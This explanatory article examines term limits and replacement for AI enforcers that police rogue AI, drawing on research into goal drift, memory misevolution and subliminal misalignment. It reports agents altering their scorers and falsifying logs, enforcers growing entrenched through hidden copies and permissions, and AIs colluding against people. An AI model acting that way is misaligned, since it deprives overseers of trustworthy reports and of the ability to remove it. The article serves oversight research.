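# Term limits and scheduled replacement for AI systems that police rogue AI

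## AI enforcers and the proposals to limit their time in service

An AI enforcer is an AI system with standing authority to detect, block or shut down other AI systems that break the rules. Under a term limit, an enforcer must be replaced by another system after a fixed period, however well it seems to work. The reasoning resembles the case for presidential term limits. Whoever holds a powerful post for long may become hard to remove, so the rules set the departure date before anyone has a reason to resist it.

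AI enforcers exist to stop rogue AIs, which are AI systems acting outside the control of anyone entitled to direct them. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, ties the term to a "loss-of-control event", in which an AI system operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended.

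Some proposals would have AI police other AI because people are slow and there are few of them to do the work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the problem for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Agents can work at superhuman speed, and in groups where some agents direct others, so a person watching in real time is likely to miss much of what happens. Rollbacks and emergency off-switches may not help, since some actions are irreversible. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the volume of activity also tires human reviewers and inclines them to accept whatever the machine shows them.

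Suppose a fleet of 12 AI enforcers guards a computing network that many organisations share. Each enforcer watches one section of the network. It reads the logs of the AI agents running there, freezes suspicious processes, cancels the credentials of agents that break the rules and, in the worst case, disconnects a machine. A human operator is responsible for the fleet. The incumbent is the enforcer now serving a section, the successor is the system due to replace it, and the handover is the period when duties pass from the incumbent to the successor.

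Two things can go wrong with an incumbent over time. Drift is a gradual change in what a system pursues or tolerates, away from what its operator approved. For example, the enforcer on section 4 might at first freeze every agent that copies its own code, then start letting some through after a year of complaints about false alarms. Entrenchment is the build-up of access, resources, knowledge or dependence that makes an incumbent hard to remove. After that year, the same enforcer might hold 40 special permissions, and nobody else might know what runs on section 4. Either problem can occur without the other, but the dangerous case is an enforcer with both.

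A lineage is a series of AI systems in which each version is trained from, or by, the one before it. If a successor belongs to the incumbent's lineage, it may have the same faults, and replacing the incumbent would then change less than it seems to.

### What exists and what is only proposed

The closest thing to an AI enforcer in use today is the AI monitor, a model that a company uses to watch its other AI agents and flag, or sometimes hold back, actions that look wrong. It normally has authority only over the company's own systems, and the company's staff can overrule it.

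Few organisations have much practice at retiring AI agents of any kind. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running, while only one in five had a process for retiring agents. The survey came from a vendor of control tools, which gains from alarming answers, so the figures are rough at best. The same paper compares control over AI agents with a power of attorney, in which the signer hands over control in writing, to a named individual, within limits, and in a form the signer can revoke. Control over an AI agent today usually passes without any of these four conditions.

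*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a "time-bounded agent lifespan" for ordinary agents as one of its safeguards. The operator sets a limit on how long an agent can persist, so that the agent shuts down automatically if whatever was directing it has gone. This rule clears up stray processes, and it has little bearing on the enforcer on section 4, whose operator relies on it every day and would gladly extend its time in service.

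Much larger enforcers have been proposed but not built. One is the AI "Leviathan" that Dan Hendrycks proposed in 2023, in which many AI agents, with help from humans, band together against any single agent that tries to exploit or dominate the rest. The name comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used it for the collective power to which individuals submit in return for protection. The proposal is modeled on what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which ordinary members of a group combine to hold down a would-be tyrant.

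The arrangement works only as long as no one agent is stronger than all the others combined. Hendrycks grants that this may not hold, because power tends to concentrate at the top. He also grants a worse problem, which is that AIs that can cooperate against a rogue can also cooperate against people. A Leviathan therefore replaces the risk from one agent with a risk from the whole system, though he thinks it plausible that a group with differing goals is safer than a single agent. To prevent collusion, he wants the AIs to remain dependent on humans, but he expects competitive pressure to work against that dependence. His discussion sets no limit on how long any member of the Leviathan serves, even though a dependence that weakens over time would be a reason to set one.

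Vermeer's study concerns an emergency in which a rogue AI has spread, or is about to spread, around the world and threatens human life on a large scale. He compares three responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. High-altitude nuclear detonations could damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but covering a tenth of the Earth's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake the first one for an attack. Shutting down the internet would hinder the rogue AI without destroying it, and the network has too many redundant routes to shut down completely. The third response is to send AI tools after the rogue AI. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work than the other two responses but calls them highly speculative.

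Vermeer describes two tools for fighting a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing resources that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would track the rogue AI from system to system and delete it. A hunter/killer must be able to break into machines, stay there, and beat an adversary that adapts. It must also remain under human control or be effectively aligned with human interests. Vermeer suspects that this ability and control may be mutually exclusive. A hunter/killer that is less independent than the rogue AI may lose to it, and guardrails may slow it too much. It might still have an advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to capture machines.

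Vermeer says digital vermin should ideally contain a kill switch for use after the crisis, but he allows that designers might leave it out, because stopping the rogue AI could matter more than cleaning up afterwards and the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it. Scheduled retirement needs a similar mechanism, which the operator of the 12 enforcers would have to guard because an intruder might use it to retire one early.

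### The argument for a limit

The argument for term limits begins with the power that the job requires. An enforcer that could only write reports would be of little use against a rogue AI that spreads in minutes. The operator has therefore given each of the 12 enforcers the power to freeze other systems' processes and cancel their credentials without human approval, which would be alarming if misused.

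Those powers tend to grow the longer an enforcer serves, and so does the context it holds. The operator grants an emergency permission during an incident, and nobody revokes it afterwards. The enforcer accumulates records of how each customer's agents behave, and other systems come to depend on its quirks. After many months without a visible mistake, checking the enforcer's decisions looks like wasted effort, so the operator's staff do less of it. All of this can happen without any scheming by the enforcer, though experiments on AI models also give some evidence of drift.

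The growth is hard to see from outside. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that even full access to a model's internal workings may not reveal why it took a particular action. Operators can check logs instead, but these can be false. *Who Can Say No?* reports that agents under evaluation in July 2026 altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. An enforcer is better placed than most systems to do the same, because the operator learns what happens on section 4 largely from the enforcer there. The result may be a hidden compromise, a failure or takeover that nobody notices until somebody replaces or inspects the system.

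An operator who cannot tell when an enforcer has become dangerous cannot know when to remove it. A fixed term avoids this problem by removing every enforcer on schedule, before the danger becomes serious, although this also discards some that are still safe.

This argument holds only if the build-up is gradual and the term is shorter than the time the build-up takes. If an enforcer on the network becomes practically impossible to remove after 30 months, a 12-month term would end in time, but a 36-month term would end six months too late. The operator does not know that the figure is 30, and the opacity that justifies the limit also makes it hard to choose its length. If an enforcer is unsound from its first day, the term limits how long it can do damage but does not prevent the damage.

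The assumption that service leads to growth can also be challenged. Human officials inevitably learn on the job, but a developer can freeze an AI model's internal parameters during its service, which prevents it from picking up bad habits in them. Its stored notes, its permissions and other people's reliance on it can still grow. Whether installing a new model would undo any of this growth depends on exactly what the operator replaces.

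### Rotation and expiry in the proposals so far

Idowu and his co-authors make the most direct proposal to rotate AI overseers. They look at how human institutions fight collusion, such as price-fixing and bid-rigging, and seek counterparts to those methods for groups of AI agents. One counterpart is an overseer agent with no stake in the task. It observes the other agents' dealings, learns to recognise suspicious coordination and can respond by slowing the agents down, forcing some randomness into their interactions or calling in a human reviewer.

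Regulatory agencies often rotate their staff so that no official grows too familiar with the firms under review. Idowu and colleagues apply this practice to AI. Operators could change the agents' model versions, reshuffle which agents deal with one another, retrain agents on fresh data, and rotate the overseers. They suggest rotating overseers because one that stays in place may become too closely fitted to the forms of collusion it already knows, and because the agents it watches may learn to exploit an arrangement that never changes.

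Both reasons concern an overseer that has gone stale, which is a different problem from one that has become entrenched. If the agents on section 4 have learned to slip past their enforcer, the operator can swap it with the enforcer on section 9 and perhaps swap them back a year later. If the enforcer on section 4 has become too powerful to remove, the swap only gives it a second section to learn. The paper's case for rotation therefore supports moving enforcers more clearly than retiring them. The proposal is also brief, with no interval or handover procedure, and the authors describe their analysis as primarily conceptual.

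Idowu and colleagues describe a loophole in punishing AI agents that also applies to term limits. If a platform bans "Model A" for collusion, its developer can change one per cent of the parameters and bring it back as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Idowu and colleagues consider it an open question when a modified agent becomes a new one. An operator who wants to keep an enforcer past its term could likewise retire it, adjust it slightly and install it as its own successor. Counting terms by lineage would close the loophole only if someone can establish which lineage a system belongs to.

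*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies rotation to the people who oversee AI. It proposes enforced breaks, shifts that spread high-stakes oversight over several people, and rotation between tasks with and without AI assistance. These measures address the concern that overseers tire, or stop thinking for themselves after long exposure to the agents' output. Tired people recover with rest, a reason for rotation that does not apply to software.

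Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, comes closer to a true fixed term in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His model is the Roman dictatorship, which gave one man temporary, extraordinary power in a crisis. Two governing bodies can declare an emergency by a two-thirds majority in each, and everyone who votes in favour gives up their institutional roles pending the outcome. The system then picks one "Warden" at random from a sealed roster of 7 to 20 candidates, which may include AI systems. The Warden receives a cryptographic key that confers authority for exactly 72 hours, but cannot use it to extend the period, change the founding charter, alter the records or issue orders that outlast the term. The key then destroys itself, and within 24 hours the Warden must answer for its conduct before a tribunal.

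Assis intends the Warden's character not to matter, because its limits are cryptographic. But the character of a capable AI would still matter, because the key's expiry ends only the authority that came with the key. The AI would keep anything else it picked up during the 72 hours, such as copies of itself on other machines or passwords to systems outside the scheme. Assis does not consider the framework deployable today, and he has not specified how severe a crisis must be to trigger it. The framework is also designed for short emergencies, whereas the 12 enforcers are on duty every day and need replacements when they leave.

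Elsewhere the idea appears only in passing. Participants in online discussions have imagined a guardian AI with a built-in term of office, after which people could choose a different model or end the arrangement. A complete scheme of fixed terms for standing AI enforcers would specify how long each enforcer serves, how its successor takes over and what happens if the incumbent resists. No such scheme is known, though older writing on guardian AIs may contain one.

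### The case for a permanent enforcer

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay about space settlement, makes the fullest case against removable enforcers. It develops the idea, from a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, that every probe sent to colonise another star system should carry a superintelligent AI as a "nightwatchman". The word alludes to the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, a government that only protects people and property.

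Forethought concludes that enforcement must be local and must act before harm occurs, mainly because space colonies would be so far apart. If a colony in one galaxy commits some outrage, its neighbours may not hear of it for millions of years, when punishment would achieve nothing. Some outrages would harm everyone. A colony might waste shared resources in a race to claim territory, create suffering on an astronomical scale or, if physics allows it, trigger vacuum decay, which would destroy everything it reached. Such disasters may be very unlikely in any one place, but with a billion galaxies of a million settled star systems each, odds of one in a trillion per system would still produce about a thousand of them.

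The nightwatchman would be an AI enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage over a colony's inhabitants, so none of them could challenge it. It would monitor industrial build-up and the creation of new superintelligent systems, and stop any outgoing probe without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. Forethought asks for complete reliability in enforcing a short universal code. Regular replacement would be hard to reconcile with that demand, since each handover would give a colony a chance to escape, and one escape could be enough to ruin everything.

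Under the proposal, legitimate authorities could still send the nightwatchmen new policies, for example after a vote to add a prohibition or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe, but the nightwatchmen themselves would stay in place. Colonies would govern themselves as they liked in matters the code doesn't cover. Forethought compares this with a single wise AI that makes every important decision, or with one set of values imposed on the whole universe, and suggests that the nightwatchman may be close to the least lock-in that still prevents catastrophe.

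The nightwatchman proposal is still a form of lock-in, as Forethought accepts. A code that is too broad or too hard to update could prevent moral progress, while one that is too easy to update is easier for rogue actors to rewrite. Identical nightwatchmen would also share any bug. Using different designs would avoid that, but each additional design makes it more likely that at least one has a flaw.

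The 12 enforcers show the size of this trade-off. Suppose any given design has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If all 12 share one design, there is a 5 per cent chance that the whole fleet is flawed. With 12 independent designs, that chance is almost zero, but the chance of at least one flawed enforcer rises to 46 per cent (1 − 0.95¹²). Variety is therefore dangerous for the nightwatchmen, because a single failure could be fatal to everyone. On the computing network, a single failure may expose a twelfth of the machines for a while, which the operator may well prefer to losing all 12 enforcers to one bug.

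Forethought also offers the option of an end date for the whole institution. The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people have settled every reachable star system, and ideally once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest, although nothing would prevent a colony from creating suffering within its own borders. The first generation of enforcers and its copies would remain in charge until that date, and no successor would take over.

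The case for permanence depends on strong security guarantees. Forethought expects that developers will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely defined remits, but says it "would probably oppose" the nightwatchman if guarantees that strong turn out to be impossible. Nobody can give such a guarantee for an enforcer today. The operator of the 12 enforcers is also close at hand and can repair most of what goes wrong. A permanent enforcer on that network would risk lock-in without the proof of security meant to justify it.

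## What builds up in an AI enforcer, and what each kind of replacement removes

When the term of the enforcer on section 4 ends, the operator has to decide what to take out of service. An enforcer has several layers that the operator can change separately. The core is a trained model, whose weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The model also has a working context (the text it is currently processing), stored notes, and the accounts, keys and computing power it can use. The final layer is the lineage, which includes the training process that produced the weights.

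The operator could restart the enforcer, wipe its memory, revoke its access, install new weights or bring in a system from a separately trained line. Any of these might be recorded as a replacement, though a restart leaves almost everything in place. Experiments on AI models give some idea of what builds up in the context, the memory and the weights, and of what later models inherit from earlier ones in the same line. The agents in the experiments described here traded stocks, wrote code, sorted hospital patients or answered customers. None worked as an enforcer, so applying the results to enforcement takes some inference.

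### Working context

The software that runs an AI agent feeds the model a growing transcript. It begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, followed by the messages the agent has received and its own earlier actions. After a busy week on section 4, the transcript might include thousands of log entries, customer complaints and past decisions. "Goal drift" is researchers' term for an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its system prompt as the transcript grows.

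In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave four models the role of portfolio manager at a fictional firm. The system prompt set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing one quarter, the agent received prices and news and then bought or sold stocks. Over 30 steps it also received messages that favoured the other goal, such as emails from unhappy stakeholders, but none that directly told it to change course.

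The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent puts into suitable stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. An agent that invests 80 per cent suitably when undisturbed and 60 per cent under pressure scores 0.2, and the maximum score is 1. When the prompt simply stated the goal, average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A blunter prompt, which told the agent to pursue its goal and completely ignore the other, significantly reduced drift in every model.

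Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness or its wish to avoid harm. Complaints about false alarms on section 4 would often make this kind of appeal, since a customer whose work has stopped can truthfully say that the enforcer is doing harm.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the other goal for a while and then return to its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, showed no measured drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps on the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones, so they would buy the right stocks again but fail to sell the wrong ones. An enforcer with the same weakness might relax a rule during an outage, apply it properly to new agents afterwards, and never withdraw the exemptions it had granted.

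Transcript length does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they filled it with nonsense replies in the agent's own name, drift increased with the number of replies. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant, and they call the evidence suggestive.

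Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading simulation with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a more explicit system prompt, and the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave each model the transcript of a run in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the assigned goal reliably.

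If the operator installs a new model on section 4 and has it continue from the incumbent's transcript, the successor may inherit the drift along with the case history. The size of the risk seems to depend on the task. Menon and colleagues also had agents order a hospital queue by insurance status, while patient deaths and messages from administrators pushed them to put the sickest first. Most models that took over a drifted transcript in this task recovered, with Qwen3-235B the main exception. The researchers suspect recovery was easier because the task was simpler. Enforcement involves many tools and ambiguous logs, so it is probably closer to the trading simulation.

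Changing the instructions without clearing the transcript can also fail. In another test by Menon and colleagues, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. An operator who tightens the rules on section 4 should therefore also restart the enforcer.

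Drift can also make an enforcer too strict. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code included comments with arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini, told to skip a security check for the sake of speed, complied at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth task. It drifted little when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed. The agents generally drifted towards values their training had already made strong, although Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when the comments opposed it. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the codebases were small and the rules somewhat contrived.

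Suppose the operator allows backup agents on section 4 to copy themselves, because the network needs backups. An enforcer with a strong trained inclination towards security might start freezing them after reading enough alarming log entries. A rogue agent could also exploit this inclination, because the agents on section 4 write much of what their enforcer reads.

A restart clears the working context. The weights did not change in any of these trading, hospital or coding experiments, so an agent restarted with its original prompt and an empty transcript should behave as it did at the beginning. It would face the same pressures again. In the coding experiment, for example, the persuasive comments were in the files, where a restarted agent would find them. But a restart is easy enough for the operator to do every night, so drift in the context alone would hardly justify retiring an enforcer.

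### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes that survive a restart. An enforcer might record which customers run unusual but harmless software, which alarms turned out to be false and which responses ended an incident quickly. The enforcer's software adds the relevant notes to the context when a similar case comes up.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how such notes affect safety. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a standard set of software problems three times and write down the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the notes but only 54.4 per cent with the notes in its context, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The notes came from ordinary programming work, and the model's weights were the same in both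 tests.

The test of whether an agent refuses to write malware is the closest of these to enforcement, because the agent has to recognise a harmful request. But it measures what the agent itself will do, whereas an enforcer judges what other agents do. A memory that weakens an agent's refusals might or might not also weaken its judgement of others.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a new request and a record of past actions with the ratings they had earned. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned high ratings before but harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent that had earned good ratings for reassurance told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Without the record, none of the models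 did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the records to test for this problem, so the figure does not estimate how often it would arise in ordinary use.

The researchers also let an agent's memory grow by itself. The agent handled customer service for simulated users over 100 rounds, and they tested it every 10. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds were the way to get high ratings. The enforcer on section 4 could learn a similar lesson if it releases a frozen agent and the complaints stop, and an inspection the week before would find nothing wrong.

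Shao and colleagues tried telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, well short of the original 99.4. Wiping the memory should work better, since the agent was safe without it. But a wipe also discards useful knowledge, so the operator has to choose what to pass on.

The operator also has to find everything that serves as memory. Some agents write small programs during one task and reuse them in later ones. Shao and colleagues tested eight models on 25 cases of this, and an average of 65.5 per cent of runs ended unsafely, either because the program had a security flaw or because the agent used a sound program carelessly. One agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.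 If an enforcer keeps the tools it has written in a different folder from its notes, wiping the notes leaves the tools in place.

An agent's sequence of working steps can also change. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve this sequence in a coding agent. The new version made three independent attempts at each task and combined them into one answer. Although this change looks harmless, the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request tends to be the most harmful. An operator who lets an enforcer tune its own procedures should therefore restore the approved settings at each replacement.

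Agents that work in groups can also keep shared records that outlast any one agent. If all 12 enforcers write to a common incident log, a mistaken lesson from section 4 may stay in that log long after the operator has wiped the section 4 enforcer. The successor will read it on its first day, and the other 11 enforcers will read it too. Replacing the enforcers one by one doesn't remove the lesson, because the log stays in place. The operator could instead delete the shared records, or have people review entries before a new enforcer reads them.

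### Credentials and resources

An enforcer's access, like that of any software, is set outside the model, in the network's list of what each account may do. The enforcer on section 4 logs in through one of those accounts. If the operator changes the weights and wipes the memory but lets the successor use the old account, the successor starts with all 40 of the incumbent's special permissions, including emergency ones that nobody needs any more.

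A good reputation can carry over in the same way. Idowu and colleagues describe platforms that give each agent a trust score based on its past compliance, so that agents with low scores are less likely to get valuable work. A successor that took over the incumbent's account on such a platform would start with a trust score based on the incumbent's behavior.

To clear this layer, the operator cancels every key the incumbent holds and issues new ones to the successor, with only the permissions the job requires. The penalties Idowu and colleagues propose for colluding agents include closing their communication channels, cutting them off from shared memory and withdrawing their tools. An operator could routinely do all of this to every departing enforcer, without having to show that it did anything wrong.

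Cancellation works only on access that the operator knows about. If staff granted six of the enforcer's 40 permissions by hand during incidents, and the register lists only the other 34, those six may survive. An enforcer with wide powers may also have read other systems' passwords, opened new accounts, scheduled programs to run later or copied itself to another machine. Cancelling its own keys affects none of these. The operator would have to change every password the enforcer could have read, and use records the enforcer could not edit to look for programs that no staff member had started.

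Other systems' dependence on the incumbent is harder to remove. If the backup software on section 4 runs only because the enforcer has learned to ignore the software's midnight rule violation, the backups will fail under a successor that enforces the rule. Revoking keys, wiping memory and changing weights all leave this dependence in place, so the operator has to repair the backup software itself.

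### Model weights

Frozen weights keep any faults they had on the first day but develop no new ones. An enforcer that keeps training on its own experience can develop new faults, and there is evidence that such training can erode safety.

Shao and colleagues examined models that had trained themselves by inventing and solving coding tasks. All of them became less safe on standard tests, although the training was not designed to teach anything harmful. The researchers then tested two models every 10 steps over 200 steps of this training. Safety declined gradually, unlike the sudden collapse of the customer-service agent's memory, so regular tests are more likely to catch the decline. The researchers also studied an agent that operates a computer and trains on tasks built around its recent failures. After the training, it no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

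Deliberate retraining also has risks. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They prepared 12 sets of harmful responses by combining each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). Harmful behaviour spread more readily to new subjects than to new tasks. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would also give harmful tutoring about money. If this carries over to enforcement, retraining an enforcer on a bad batch of decisions about one kind of agent could affect its decisions about every kind.

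It is unclear whether an operator can repair damaged weights. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples from almost any one of the 12 sets brought the rate of harmful responses close to zero. In Shao and colleagues' study, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses in one self-trained model from 59.5 to only 62.75 per cent. Askin and colleagues were repairing damage from a short course of narrow training, which may be easier to undo than damage from a long course of self-training. Both groups judged the repair by how models answered test questions, which could miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions.

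Reinstalling an archived copy of the original weights removes whatever training in service has added, but not faults that were there from the beginning. To fix those, the operator needs different weights. GPT-5.1 recovered from drifted transcripts that misled Qwen3-235B, which is some reason to expect different weights to help. But unless the operator also clears the context and memory, the new weights would still be working from everything the old ones left there.

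### The lineage and its training process

The incumbent may have helped to produce the new weights that replace it. AI systems now take part in several stages of building other AI systems. Askin and colleagues describe distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the output or judgements of a "teacher" model, as a standard step in developing language models. AI also writes training data and grades results. In the same study, one Google model wrote 4,100 training prompts for each of the 12 sets, and another scored the trained models' answers.

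The operator of the enforcer on section 4 would be tempted to train its successor on the incumbent's decisions, because no other source can supply a year's worth of decisions about real agents. If the incumbent has drifted, some of those decisions will be wrong, and careful reviewers might find and remove them. Subliminal learning is harder to catch, because the successor can pick up the fault from the incumbent's data even when the data look unrelated to it.

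Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. In their best-known experiment, a teacher model with a strong preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the rest. The student developed the same preference. Students also picked up misaligned behaviour from numbers, code or written reasoning that a misaligned teacher had generated.

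The effect seemed to occur only when the student began from the same starting weights as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues did not find it between models with different starting weights, and they gave a mathematical reason why shared starting weights matter, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Training adjusts a student's weights so that its output becomes more like the teacher's. If the two models started from the same weights, then under suitable conditions this adjustment moves the student's weights in the direction the teacher's have already moved, whatever the training data are about. The student therefore picks up other traits of the teacher as well. An operator could have concluded that a successor with different starting weights could safely learn from the incumbent.

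Tang and colleagues have since shown that a preference can pass from teacher to student without shared starting weights. They trained small teacher models to favour a particular animal, then trained students on filtered number sequences the teachers had written. They trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students favoured the animal more than any control did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 per cent of students favoured it more than any control did. The median gain was only 0.8 points, although the largest was 61.1.

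Shared starting weights therefore made transfer much stronger in Pythia but mattered less elsewhere. In OLMo, a second model family, students with different starting weights but the same training text gained slightly more than students with the same starting weights but different text. Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. With this method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Most of this work used very small models and harmless preferences for animals. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

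Some researchers consider the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a compact correction to add to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized corrections and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues report a counterexample, a small Pythia model that acquired a preference when they trained all of its weights. Nief and colleagues worked with larger models that had already learned to follow instructions, so both results may be right for the models tested. The counterexample still shows that avoiding LoRA does not always prevent the effect.

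Nief and colleagues also found that the trait depends heavily on the system prompt. One student, trained under its model family's standard prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given that prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. With an empty prompt, the figure was 12.9 per cent. The researchers take this dependence as a sign of fragility, but it would also make an inherited fault easy to miss. A successor might pass an inspection under one prompt and show the fault under the prompt it uses in service, so the operator should test it under that exact prompt.

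Askin and colleagues tested whether a model they had misaligned could pass on its misalignment by training a student on harmless prompts. Teacher and student came from the same original model. The student became misaligned even when it wrote all of its own training text and the teacher only scored how likely each word was. The effect was stronger than when the student copied the teacher's answers. Reviewers who read every line of an enforcer's training text could therefore miss the problem, because the harmful influence would come from the scores. An aligned teacher also restored good behaviour in misaligned students, which would help an operator who had a trustworthy teacher.

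Testing the incumbent before it teaches is a limited safeguard. In some of Tang and colleagues' experiments, teachers with equally strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on how the preferences had appeared in the teachers' own training documents.

The safest successor would therefore start from different weights, and would be neither trained on the incumbent's output nor scored by it. If the incumbent's records are too valuable to leave out of training, starting from different weights may reduce the risk but will not remove it. Starting from the incumbent's weights and training on its decisions is the riskiest option, and probably the cheapest. Letting the incumbent help choose its successor would also be unwise, because models may be biased toward successors from their own product line.

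Even a separately trained model may share some tendencies with the one it replaces. In the coding experiments by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, from rival companies, both drifted towards privacy when comments in the code argued for it. Switching to a different developer's model removes what the incumbent has passed on, but not habits that both developers have instilled independently.

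### When a modified copy counts as a new system

A term limit has to define what counts as a successor, or an operator could replace "Model A" with a slightly altered "Model A.1". Idowu and colleagues compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners replace every plank. The puzzle is a practical problem for AI systems because a developer can copy a model, alter it slightly or start it again with different random settings at almost no cost.

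Counting changed weights does not show how differently an enforcer will behave. A LoRA correction for a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns may involve training only 65,536 numbers, equivalent to 0.4 per cent of the 16.8 million in the table. Adding the correction can still change every number in the table slightly. The same modification therefore counts as 0.4 per cent if we count the numbers trained, or 100 per cent if we count the numbers changed. Askin and colleagues used LoRA to turn well-behaved models into broadly misaligned ones, while a much larger change might leave an old fault intact.

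*How to Count AIs*, a legal paper about liability for harm caused by AI agents, distinguishes two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human who is responsible for it. Thick identity sorts AI systems into distinct units that persist over time and have stable, coherent goals. Thin identity would help the operator trace who granted each of the 40 permissions in section 4. It would not show whether the enforcer has changed, because the same operator is responsible for the incumbent and the successor.

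Thick identity is closer to the right test for a term limit. A successor with the same drifted goals as the incumbent counts as the same enforcer for the purposes of the limit, no matter how many weights have changed. But the operator cannot observe goals directly, which is why it needs a fixed term.

The paper's solution is the "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run, and that could own property, make contracts and go to court. The AIs in charge would want to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, so each A-corp should settle into a coherent unit that courts can hold liable. This might work for liability, but it would suit term limits badly. An A-corp would keep its property and contracts when the AIs running it changed, so the credentials and resources that a replacement should clear would remain. The incumbents would also have a reason to admit only successors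 that share their goals.

A workable rule could rely on a system's history, which the operator can document. An enforcer would count as new only if it started with an empty context, a reviewed memory and new credentials, and if its weights were not derived from the incumbent's weights or trained on the incumbent's output or scores. "Model A.1" would fail this test. But AI-written text is common in training data, so a strict reading could put nearly every model in one lineage. The operator would have to set a threshold. For example, it could ignore text that reached the successor through the public internet but count any records that came directly from section 4.

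Under such a rule, a full replacement combines all five measures in the table below. None of the experiments in the table used an enforcement task.

| Layer | What can build up | Evidence | What clears it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | Copied patterns, persuasive messages, old exemptions | Trading, hospital and coding simulations (Arike and colleagues; Menon and colleagues; Saebo and colleagues) | Restart with an empty transcript | Stored notes, and the same pressures in the logs |
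| Stored memory | False lessons, flawed tools, altered procedures | Coding and customer-service agents (Shao and colleagues) | Memory wipe that includes tools and settings | Shared records that other agents keep |
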